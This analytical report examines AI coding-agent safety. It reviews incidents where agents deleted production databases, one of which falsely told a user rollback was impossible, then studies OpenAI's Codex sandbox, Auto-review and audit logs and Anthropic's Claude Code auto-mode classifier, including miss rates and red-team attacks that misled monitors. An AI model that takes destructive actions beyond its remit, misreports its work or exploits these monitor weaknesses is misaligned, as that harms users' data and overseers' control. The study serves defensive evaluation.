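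A better log could have settled several arguments about the incident, though it would not have saved the data. Crane published the exact command, so the immediate cause is clear. But Crane did not mention in the post whether Cursor's approval prompts were on, and the only evidence of why the agent chose that volume is the agent's own explanation.

Two kinds of test could have exposed the problem. A tester could copy the project, leave a powerful token for a disposable account in an unrelated file, break the staging credential and watch what the agent does. But if the agent misuses the token in one run out of 200, 20 runs have a 90% chance of missing it. Testing the token itself is much easier, because one attempt to delete a disposable volume with the domain token would have shown that the token allowed it. Enforced limits are easier to test than instructions, since a tester can often check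 a permission in a few attempts but may need hundreds of runs to estimate how reliably a model follows an instruction.

The test also has to follow the route an agent would take. Cooper first told Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and added, "We have evals for this," without saying which ones. Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, which submits every destructive operation for review before it takes effect. Those tests would not have caught another company's agent calling the API directly.

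### Making deletion reversible

Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. These delays give customers time to undo mistaken deletions by agents, employees or scripts, even if nobody predicted what an agent would do and the agent didn't recognise a live database.

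Delaying permanent deletion helps only if someone notices the loss in time. If an agent deletes a little-used volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody looks until Monday, the 48 hours are over. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan get seven days of history for production databases, so they can't use it to reverse damage they notice on the eighth day. Restoring data also doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime. PocketOS recovered its bookings, but the rental companies had already gone through Saturday morning without them.

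Backups are also of little use to people who don't know they have them. Lemkin's agent told him that rollback was impossible, and the backups appeared to be gone on Crane's screen. SaaStr concluded that companies need recovery procedures they have checked independently of the AI. The simplest check is to practise restoring the data before anything goes wrong.

Later incidents suggest that this is still needed with newer models. In July 2026, a developer's Claude Opus 5 agent mistook a live database for a test one, and backups recovered only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026). In October, an agent with access to a production server erased months of work on a finished TV season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. These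 are individual news stories, so they can't show whether such accidents are becoming more or less common per session.

### Who was responsible

Replit supplied both the agent and the database, and Masad accepted that the deletion should have been impossible. The Stack faults Lemkin for believing what the agent said about rollback, which the documentation contradicted. But that criticism is about the recovery, not the deletion, and a customer could reasonably expect a platform for beginners to keep test and live data apart.

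Responsibility for the PocketOS deletion is harder to assign because four companies were involved. Anthropic made the model that generated the deletion request, and Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, not a cheap substitute. But Anthropic did not control the token or the storage, and Crane put off the question of how much blame the model deserves. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no public statement from Anthropic or Cursor.

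Crane complains that Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from destroying production systems. Cursor has a partial defence in its security page. Every terminal command needs approval by default, and Cursor advises against the setting that runs everything. It also warns that its list of pre-approved commands is not a security control. The agent used a terminal command to contact Railway, so either someone had relaxed the default, someone approved the command, or the safeguard failed. If PocketOS had turned approvals off, it would share the blame, though turning them off is understandable for people who accept nearly every prompt anyway.

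Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully permissioned token and called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Crane had already pointed out that Railway promoted a new connection for AI agents the day before the deletion. The agent at PocketOS didn't use this connection, which Abdelwahab says uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to PocketOS's decision to give an agent access to production. Crane would dispute that this was a decision, since nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do. But PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway.

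Railway could probably have prevented the lasting damage most easily. It already had a 48-hour delay on deletions made through its dashboard, and it extended the delay to the API within days of the incident. PocketOS could have protected itself almost as easily by sending a nightly copy of its database to another provider, using a credential that the agent could not reach.

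## How OpenAI runs its coding agent internally: boundaries and audit logs

PocketOS did not know what its token allowed, and Crane's account did not establish whether Cursor's approval prompts were on. A large employer whose staff use coding agents every day needs to be sure of both. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its setup in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, with example settings for each layer. The article covers employees' use of Codex, not the company's model evaluations, some of which ran without these safeguards in July 2026. It is good evidence of how the safeguards fit together, but because it gives no incident figures, it is weak evidence of how much harm they prevent.

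### Where Codex can act

Codex runs commands on the employee's own computer. The operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and OpenAI says that any program the command starts inherits them. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to change them. In the default mode, workspace-write, it can also edit files in the project directory and temporary folders, but it has no internet access. A third mode removes the sandbox, and OpenAI does not let its employees choose it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the folder that holds a project's version history stays read-only even in workspace-write mode, so a mistake by the agent could ruin recent edits but not the saved versions.

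The default mode restricts reading much less. Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer, so an agent in the same situation as PocketOS's could still have found the stray token, although it would have needed approval to contact Railway. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* shows how administrators can block Codex from reading particular files, such as those that usually hold passwords. The settings OpenAI published for its own staff include no such restrictions.

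The approval policy determines when Codex has to ask the user for approval. Under the on-request policy, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks before it does anything outside. The user can approve one action, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. This protection is weaker for external tools that users connect. Codex always asks before a call that the tool's own description marks as destructive, but this helps only if the tool's maker labelled the call correctly.

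For network access, OpenAI allows the domains it expects Codex to need, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its example allows Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's own domains, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Web searches return pages from an index OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which gives attackers fewer chances to plant instructions. To let Codex talk to programs on the same computer, OpenAI lifted the default block on private network addresses in general. In OpenAI's documentation, it recommends this only to people who want that wider access, and offers the narrower option of listing a single local address.

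Employees must sign in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, so each session's activity appears in the company's compliance logs. Their login credentials are kept in the operating system's protected store. This setup does not protect other passwords and tokens stored in files.

Command rules match commands by how they begin. At OpenAI, rules let an agent run commands outside the sandbox without approval to view a proposed code change on GitHub or inspect the state of a server cluster. Other rules can block a command or require approval for it. Users can easily write a rule that is too broad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which let the agent run any Python program it wrote. One configuration file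 always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

Administrators can overrule such choices by setting requirements, which users cannot override. Managed defaults apply when Codex starts, but users can change them during a session. A command rule set as a requirement can only forbid a command or require approval for it, and the strictest matching rule applies, so one central rule could override all those Python exceptions. Administrators can also misconfigure requirements. If an employee belongs to two groups with different cloud-managed requirements, Codex applies only those of the first matching group, so a restriction set only for the second has no effect.

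### Automatic review at the boundary

Trębacz and colleagues observe that users frustrated by frequent approval requests turn the sandbox off, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second Codex agent answers the requests in the user's place. The idea is the same as Anthropic's permission classifier, but Auto-review covers only actions that would otherwise have waited for a person's approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that turning the feature on does not widen the sandbox or open the network.

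The reviewer gets a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their results, plus the exact action that needs approval, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It then rates the action's risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and critical-risk actions never run. If the review crashes or times out, the action does not run.

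The reason Trębacz and colleagues give for using a separate agent is that training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to judge one action. But the reviewer is also an OpenAI model, so the two could share the blind spots that Ghanem warns about.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A person would have faced three interruptions instead of 720. These figures measure convenience, not whether the 713 approvals were right. In OpenAI's safety tests the reviewer denied about 90% of the overeager actions invented for the tests, but red-teamers found ways to mislead it.

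Nobody reviewed the other 9,280 actions in the sample, so safety depends heavily on the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could word its requests to look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### One request through the layers

Suppose a developer asks Codex to find out why last night's build crashed. The agent finds a crash report that contains customers' email addresses. It generates a command to upload the report to crashview.example, a fictional analysis site that nobody at the company has used. The table shows, in simplified order, how OpenAI's published settings apply to the command.

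| Layer | What happens | What the log gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and requirements | Codex starts in workspace-write mode under the developer's company account | The model, the sandbox mode and the approval policy, then the developer's request |
| Command rules | No rule covers the upload command, so it starts inside the sandbox | A decision with "configuration" as its source, but only if a rule had applied |
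| Sandbox | The command can read the report but can't connect to the internet directly | The command's duration, whether it succeeded, and a snippet of its output |
| Network rules | The site is on neither list, so the upload needs approval | The network proxy's refusal |
| Approval policy | Codex sends a request to the reviewer | The decision, once the reviewer has made it |
| Auto-review | The reviewer sees private data going to a site the developer never mentioned, and denies the request | The denial, with a transcript of the review on the developer's computer |

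Codex sends the main agent the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent can take a safer route, such as analysing the report on the developer's machine, or stop and ask. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The developer can still approve the upload by hand, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer sees the approval and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

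If the agent in this example had chosen Pastebin, the network rules would have blocked the upload outright. If the developer had named crashview.example in the original request, the reviewer might have treated that as authorisation. If the site had been on the allowed list, the upload would have gone through without review, whatever the file contained, because a domain rule checks only the destination.

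### Changes since May 2026

Codex has changed several times since OpenAI's article. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), from a blog independent of OpenAI, reports that in August OpenAI retired the "untrusted" approval policy, under which Codex asked for approval before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. Companies that still want a person to check such commands now have to write command rules for them, so safety depends more on the sandbox.

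The same blog reports a fix to the sandbox. On Linux and Windows, the sandbox had been allowing access to files whose permissions it could not determine, for example on some network drives. Codex now blocks access to such files, as it already did on Macs. If the blog is right, the sandbox had this flaw on two of its three operating systems when OpenAI described the sandbox in May. This flaw, like the Plan Mode bug in Cursor, is a reason to test an enforced limit before relying on it.

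OpenAI is also testing permission profiles, which put file and network rules in one named policy. For example, a profile can let the agent edit a project but not read its files that contain passwords. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, profiles do not combine with the older sandbox settings. If any configuration file still contains one of those settings, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the profile, so a team could write a strict profile that never takes effect. An administrator can prevent this by listing the profiles that employees may use. Codex then refuses all others, including any that later versions add.

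The general approach has stayed the same. *Codex サンドボックスの内部* ("Inside the Codex sandbox") (Bolin, November 2026) describes it as defence in depth, with the model's training as the foundation and Codex's protections added on top. OpenAI also uses the sandbox and Auto-review for persistent agents such as OpenClaw, together with agent identities and monitoring.

### What the agent's own log adds

Ordinary security software records that a program started, a file changed or a computer attempted a connection. In the crash report example, it would show that an upload tool launched by Codex tried to reach an unknown site. That alert could have at least three explanations: the developer asked for the upload, the agent decided on it by itself, or a web page the agent had read contained hidden instructions to send crash reports there.

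Codex's log can usually help the company tell whether an agent's attempt to reach a site was expected behaviour, a well-meant mistake or the result of an attack. OpenAI says the log includes the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, the use of connected tools and the network proxy's decisions. If the prompt names the site, the behaviour was probably expected. If neither the prompt nor any earlier tool result mentions the site, the agent probably made a well-meant mistake. If a tool result contains hidden instructions, the company is under attack and should check whether other employees' agents have read the same page.

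When security software raises an alert about Codex, OpenAI's AI triage agent reads the log, starting from the original request, and writes an analysis. The security team reviews the analysis to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from events that need escalation. OpenAI does not report how often the triage agent is right. A prompt injection that misleads Codex could also mislead the triage agent, a weakness Shavit and colleagues saw in automatic monitoring. Human review offers some protection, provided the team looks at the log as well as the analysis.

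*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a fuller log that records the agent's goals, plans, intended tool calls and confidence scores, so that a monitor can detect when a plan drifts from the task. In the paper's example, a hospital agent that should summarise one patient's record starts querying the whole database. A list of the queries would be enough to reveal this, though a recorded plan might reveal it earlier if the agent follows the plan.

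OpenAI also uses its logs to adjust the limits. Staff check how often the network rules block or interrupt work and which connected tools people use. Trębacz and colleagues discovered the overly broad Python rules in internal traffic. OpenAI also advises widening the sandbox slightly when too many routine actions need review, for example by adding one scratch folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

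### Making changes to a log detectable

An investigator has to trust that nobody has edited the log. Khan and colleagues list the lack of tamper-evident audit trails among the gaps in AI governance, and few agent frameworks keep even structured logs. A common remedy is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, called its hash. Cryptographers design these functions so that changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and so that finding a second text with the same hash is impractical. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

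hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 31, add the number of letters in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Text | Letters | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload requested | 15 | 31 × 0 + 15 = 15 | 015 |
| 2 | upload denied | 12 | 31 × 15 + 12 = 477 | 477 |
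| 3 | task stopped | 11 | 31 × 477 + 11 = 14,798 | 798 |

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to "upload approved", which has 14 letters. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 31 × 15 + 14 = 479, but the stored hash is 477. If the forger replaces 477 with 479, the second entry passes but the third fails, because 31 × 479 + 11 = 14,860, which gives 860 instead of the stored 798.

The forger could then replace the third hash as well. The log would be consistent again, and only someone who had kept the old final value, 798, could tell that it had changed. A company therefore has to copy the latest hash regularly to a system that neither the agent nor its user can alter. The company can also use the copy to detect whether anyone has removed entries from the end, since a shortened chain is still consistent. The toy function is far too weak for real use. "Upload passed" and "upload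 denied" both have twelve letters, so replacing one with the other would leave every hash unchanged.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. OpenAI's May article doesn't mention hash chains. Sending the log to a separate system gives some of the same protection, because someone who edits the files on a laptop can't reach the copy. Auto-review's transcripts stay on the employee's computer by default. A sandboxed agent normally can't write to the folder that holds them, but the employee can still edit them.

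### What logging costs and where it fails

Prompts can contain source code, customer data and private remarks, and tool results may be just as sensitive. OpenAI therefore hides the text of prompts in exported logs by default and advises customers to leave it hidden unless their policy explicitly permits storing it. OpenAI's own internal settings record the text. If it were hidden, the log would show only the length of each prompt, and the triage agent could not tell from the prompt whether the developer had asked for the upload.

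Companies can make logs less intrusive without losing all of their benefit. OpenAI recommends sending logs only to systems the company controls, limiting who can read them and for how long, and removing sensitive text when the log arrives. Each step has drawbacks. For example, a company that deletes logs after 30 days can't use them to investigate an attack it discovers 40 days later.

Even with a full log, investigators have to infer why the agent acted as it did. The event types OpenAI lists do not include the model's reasoning, which would be unreliable evidence anyway. In the crash report case, an investigator could see that the agent chose the site without prompting, but could only guess whether it misjudged the risk or never registered the email addresses.

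The log may also be missing. Codex doesn't export logs until someone turns the feature on, and OpenAI's documentation lists the log settings among the managed defaults, which users can change during a session. If a company runs the command-line version of Codex with network access off, the sandbox also prevents the log from reaching a collector elsewhere until an administrator makes an exception.

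A log records what an agent has already done, so it could not have stopped the PocketOS deletion. It can still limit the damage from a slower attack, such as a planted web page that catches several employees' agents over a few days, if someone reads the first alert early enough. OpenAI's triage agent starts investigating when security software flags something unusual. A harmful edit to a project file looks like ordinary work, so the software may not flag it, and the log entry that explains it could go unread.

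## Claude Code's auto mode: testing a replacement for human approval

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code covers more of an agent's work than OpenAI's Auto-review, because its permission classifier checks most shell commands and network requests, not only those that need to leave a sandbox. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and has since made it the default. The company has also compared the classifier's performance with that of the human approvers it replaces.

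### How users supervise Claude Code

Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August that they accepted 97%. A perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of prompts if 97% of the requested actions were harmless, so neither rate proves that users were inattentive. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. But a plan contains more to object to, and users might reject one because it is poorly designed rather than dangerous.

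Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules with almost the same effect, because they allowed any program in a language such as Python. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, who started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

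Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published a month before auto mode, examined how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

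Anthropic's explanation is that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. Another possibility is that people who distrusted the agent gave up long before their 750th session.

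Interruptions are a weak substitute for approvals when an action is dangerous. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A person also has to be watching at the right moment, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but few people will watch a screen closely through the longest 0.1%, which lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

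Most agent actions carry little risk. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This is a rough estimate because Claude classified the calls, often without knowing what happened outside the conversation. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls would take about eight irreversible actions, and a person approving every call would have to spot those eight among the thousand. Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require human approval of every action.

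### How auto mode decides

Claude Code can read and search files without review because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review because users can reverse those edits through version control, the stored history of a project's changes. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, connected tools and edits outside the project. Users' narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists some exceptions, such as edits to certain protected files inside the project, which the classifier also reviews.

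The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict and is told to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again and writes out its reasoning before it decides. Reasoning is slower and more expensive, so Anthropic reserves it for the few actions that look suspicious.

The default instructions in March contained more than twenty rules about what to block, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier must also judge whether the user authorised the action. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, and a remark such as "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access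 to billing data, and Claude Code tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because these could lead it to a bad decision, for example by stating that the user had implicitly agreed. Anthropic also removes tool results from the classifier's input, since attackers plant instructions there. This addresses a problem Shavit and colleagues raised in 2023, that a prompt injection could hijack both an agent and its monitor. A separate detector scans the tool results and warns the agent if anything looks like an attack.

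The classifier isn't shown the results, so if the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't check whether that number came from a search or the agent made it up. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

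When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The March version ended unattended runs at this point because there was no user to ask, but the current version skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

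Users can also set limits in the conversation. If someone types "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit was a request of this kind, but it relied entirely on the agent to comply. In auto mode, a second model would have checked each command against it. But the classifier finds restrictions by rereading the conversation, so they can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session. For anything that needs a firm guarantee, the documentation recommends a deny rule, which the software enforces in every mode.

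### The trade-off between misses and false positives

In March, Anthropic published results from three sets of actions. It used the first to measure the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks, and the other two to measure the miss rate.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
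| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would block about 850 of 10,000 routine actions, and the second reduces that to about 40. However, the two stages together miss more of the dangerous actions than the first would alone, including roughly one in six of the real overeager ones. Anthropic could have used only the stricter first stage, but that would have interrupted users more often, and frequent interruptions were why so many had turned the prompts off.

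Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than correct blocks, because dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, then at the March rates the classifier would block about eight of those and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. The agent can usually recover from a mistaken block by trying another route. But a user who sees mostly mistaken blocks may start overriding them by habit, which would bring back the original problem.

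The 17% is the least certain of the three results because it comes from only 52 actions. Nine misses in 52 is 17.3%. A standard way to find the range of true rates compatible with such a result is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of actions and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52 and n = 52, this gives (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074, or about 9% to 30%. A true miss rate of 9% would produce about five misses on average in a test of this size, and a rate of 30% would produce about 16. Nine misses is barely plausible in either case. The same formula gives a much narrower range for the synthetic leaks, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but we can infer little from it about the miss rate for real leaks.

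The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and how the 52 actions were chosen may affect the result as much. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what information the classifier receives. Systems developed this way usually score better on the test set than on new cases.

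### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project's code). The classifier could wrongly treat that request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

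In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a higher miss rate on requests like this, with auto mode letting through 81% of out-of-scope actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They do not consider this figure comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) used the same 128 tasks to investigate why this happens. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), too small a difference to show that it could tell them apart.

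Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and reran the classifier on the same recorded actions. Misses fell from 67% to 8%, and false positives from 42% to 2%. The miss rate before the change was 67% here rather than 54% because the classifier's verdicts vary between runs. On the same 24 actions with the original wording, it made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three rounds, so a single run of a small test can mislead.

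Much of the high miss rate came from missing information. Yang and colleagues also tested Codex and Qwen Code, and across the three products 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so no reviewer limited to that material could have known the rule. This makes the benchmark harsh, but real users also leave information out of their requests. A person approving their own agent's actions has an advantage over any classifier because they know what they meant.

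A more capable classifier did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But Opus 5.5 refused all the second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134 on 224 authorised actions from another set of tasks.

Stating the scope helped the agent as well as the classifier. When Claude Code repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentences, it proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Users who write their own will sometimes forget a restriction or get one wrong, which the experiment did not test.

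Sometimes the request is clear but the command does more than the user knows. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which auto mode allowed a database update the user had asked for, but the command also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running such commands in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. In this case the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough reason to block the command. Approvals took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The method should work best for local files and databases. A deletion at a cloud provider, like the one at PocketOS, would be harder to rehearse without a copy of the provider's system.

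### Comparing people with the classifier

Before making auto mode the default in August, Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands.

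| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier missed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

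These figures also show that an inattentive person adds little to the classifier. The classifier alone let through 116 dangerous commands, and adding the testers reduced that to 110. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six. They blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so commands that were hard for the classifier to catch tended to be hard for the testers too.

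The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which supports the idea of approval fatigue. The classifier's rate did not change. But fatigue can't explain most of the result, since even early in a session the testers approved about five dangerous commands in six.

The testers were not working on their own code, and this may explain more. They had no data to lose and no colleagues to answer to, and they may not have known which files in the test environment mattered. Developers are more likely to recognise a command that would delete their own database, and they have a stronger reason to stop it. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating their work, which might have made them more careful than usual. The study is strong evidence that people can click through an obviously dangerous prompt, but 13.6% may not be the rate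 for developers at work.

The classifier's result also has limits. The test used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the March misses came mostly from cases where consent was unclear. The comparison also leaves out false positives, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's August article gives no new false-positive rate alongside the 89%. The testers represent people who click through prompts, and Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

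### Attacks by outside testers

Ordinary commands don't show how the classifier performs when someone is trying to defeat it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three kinds of test: inserting failures of varying severity into real coding sessions, running existing monitor benchmarks, and simulating hostile agents that adapt as they go. Anthropic responded to the successful attacks mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

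The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in the retest, which included attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Unseen attacks matter because a developer can easily block the attacks it has been shown without improving on any others. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Because a fix can introduce new misses like these, testers need to repeat old attacks afterward as well as try new ones.

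The cycle of finding, fixing and retesting is good evidence that the classifier improved against this style of attack, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. The miss rates come from Anthropic, and Apollo's own short account doesn't include any.

Apollo Research also lists design questions that the exercise left open. One is when the monitor should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it would stop many changes that never cause harm, while waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to catch it. Another is how much context the monitor should get. More context helped the classifier against Apollo's attacks, but it also raises costs and gives attackers more places to hide instructions. Apollo expects to repeat such tests when developers release new versions of their monitors.

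Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a separate test of prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would do serious harm, such as leaking private data or committing fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Auto-review, succeeded in 5.83% of attempts, though OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

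The test provides more evidence about the Claude models than about auto mode, because the models resisted nearly every attack by themselves. When Trajectory Labs ran the same models with permission checks off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, by comparison, Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

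Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the attempts were independent, the result would rule out a true success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because a model that resists the attack once will probably resist it again. If all ten runs always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent observations and the upper limit would be about 4%, so the true limit is somewhere between 0.4% and 4%.

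Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the 72 scenarios did not include. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher's attack later in August succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of every five runs. Before that attack became public, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

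### Harm in real sessions

For the remaining comparison, Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

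This is the only one of Anthropic's comparisons that covers harm in users' own projects, but it looks only at flagged sessions, so the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag as well as on how many harmful ones occur. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm and are flagged. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally safe. Anthropic would need the rate of harm among all sessions, or a random sample of them, to rule this out.

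Users also choose their mode, and their choices may make manual approval look worse. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies for Anthropic. At the payroll company Gusto, Chad Kunsman leaves auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. Users' choices could also make auto mode look worse, if people use it for longer and more ambitious tasks. Only an experiment that assigned the mode at random could separate the effect of auto mode from the effect of these choices.

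Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but someone would have to check the blocked actions to know how many of the blocks were right.

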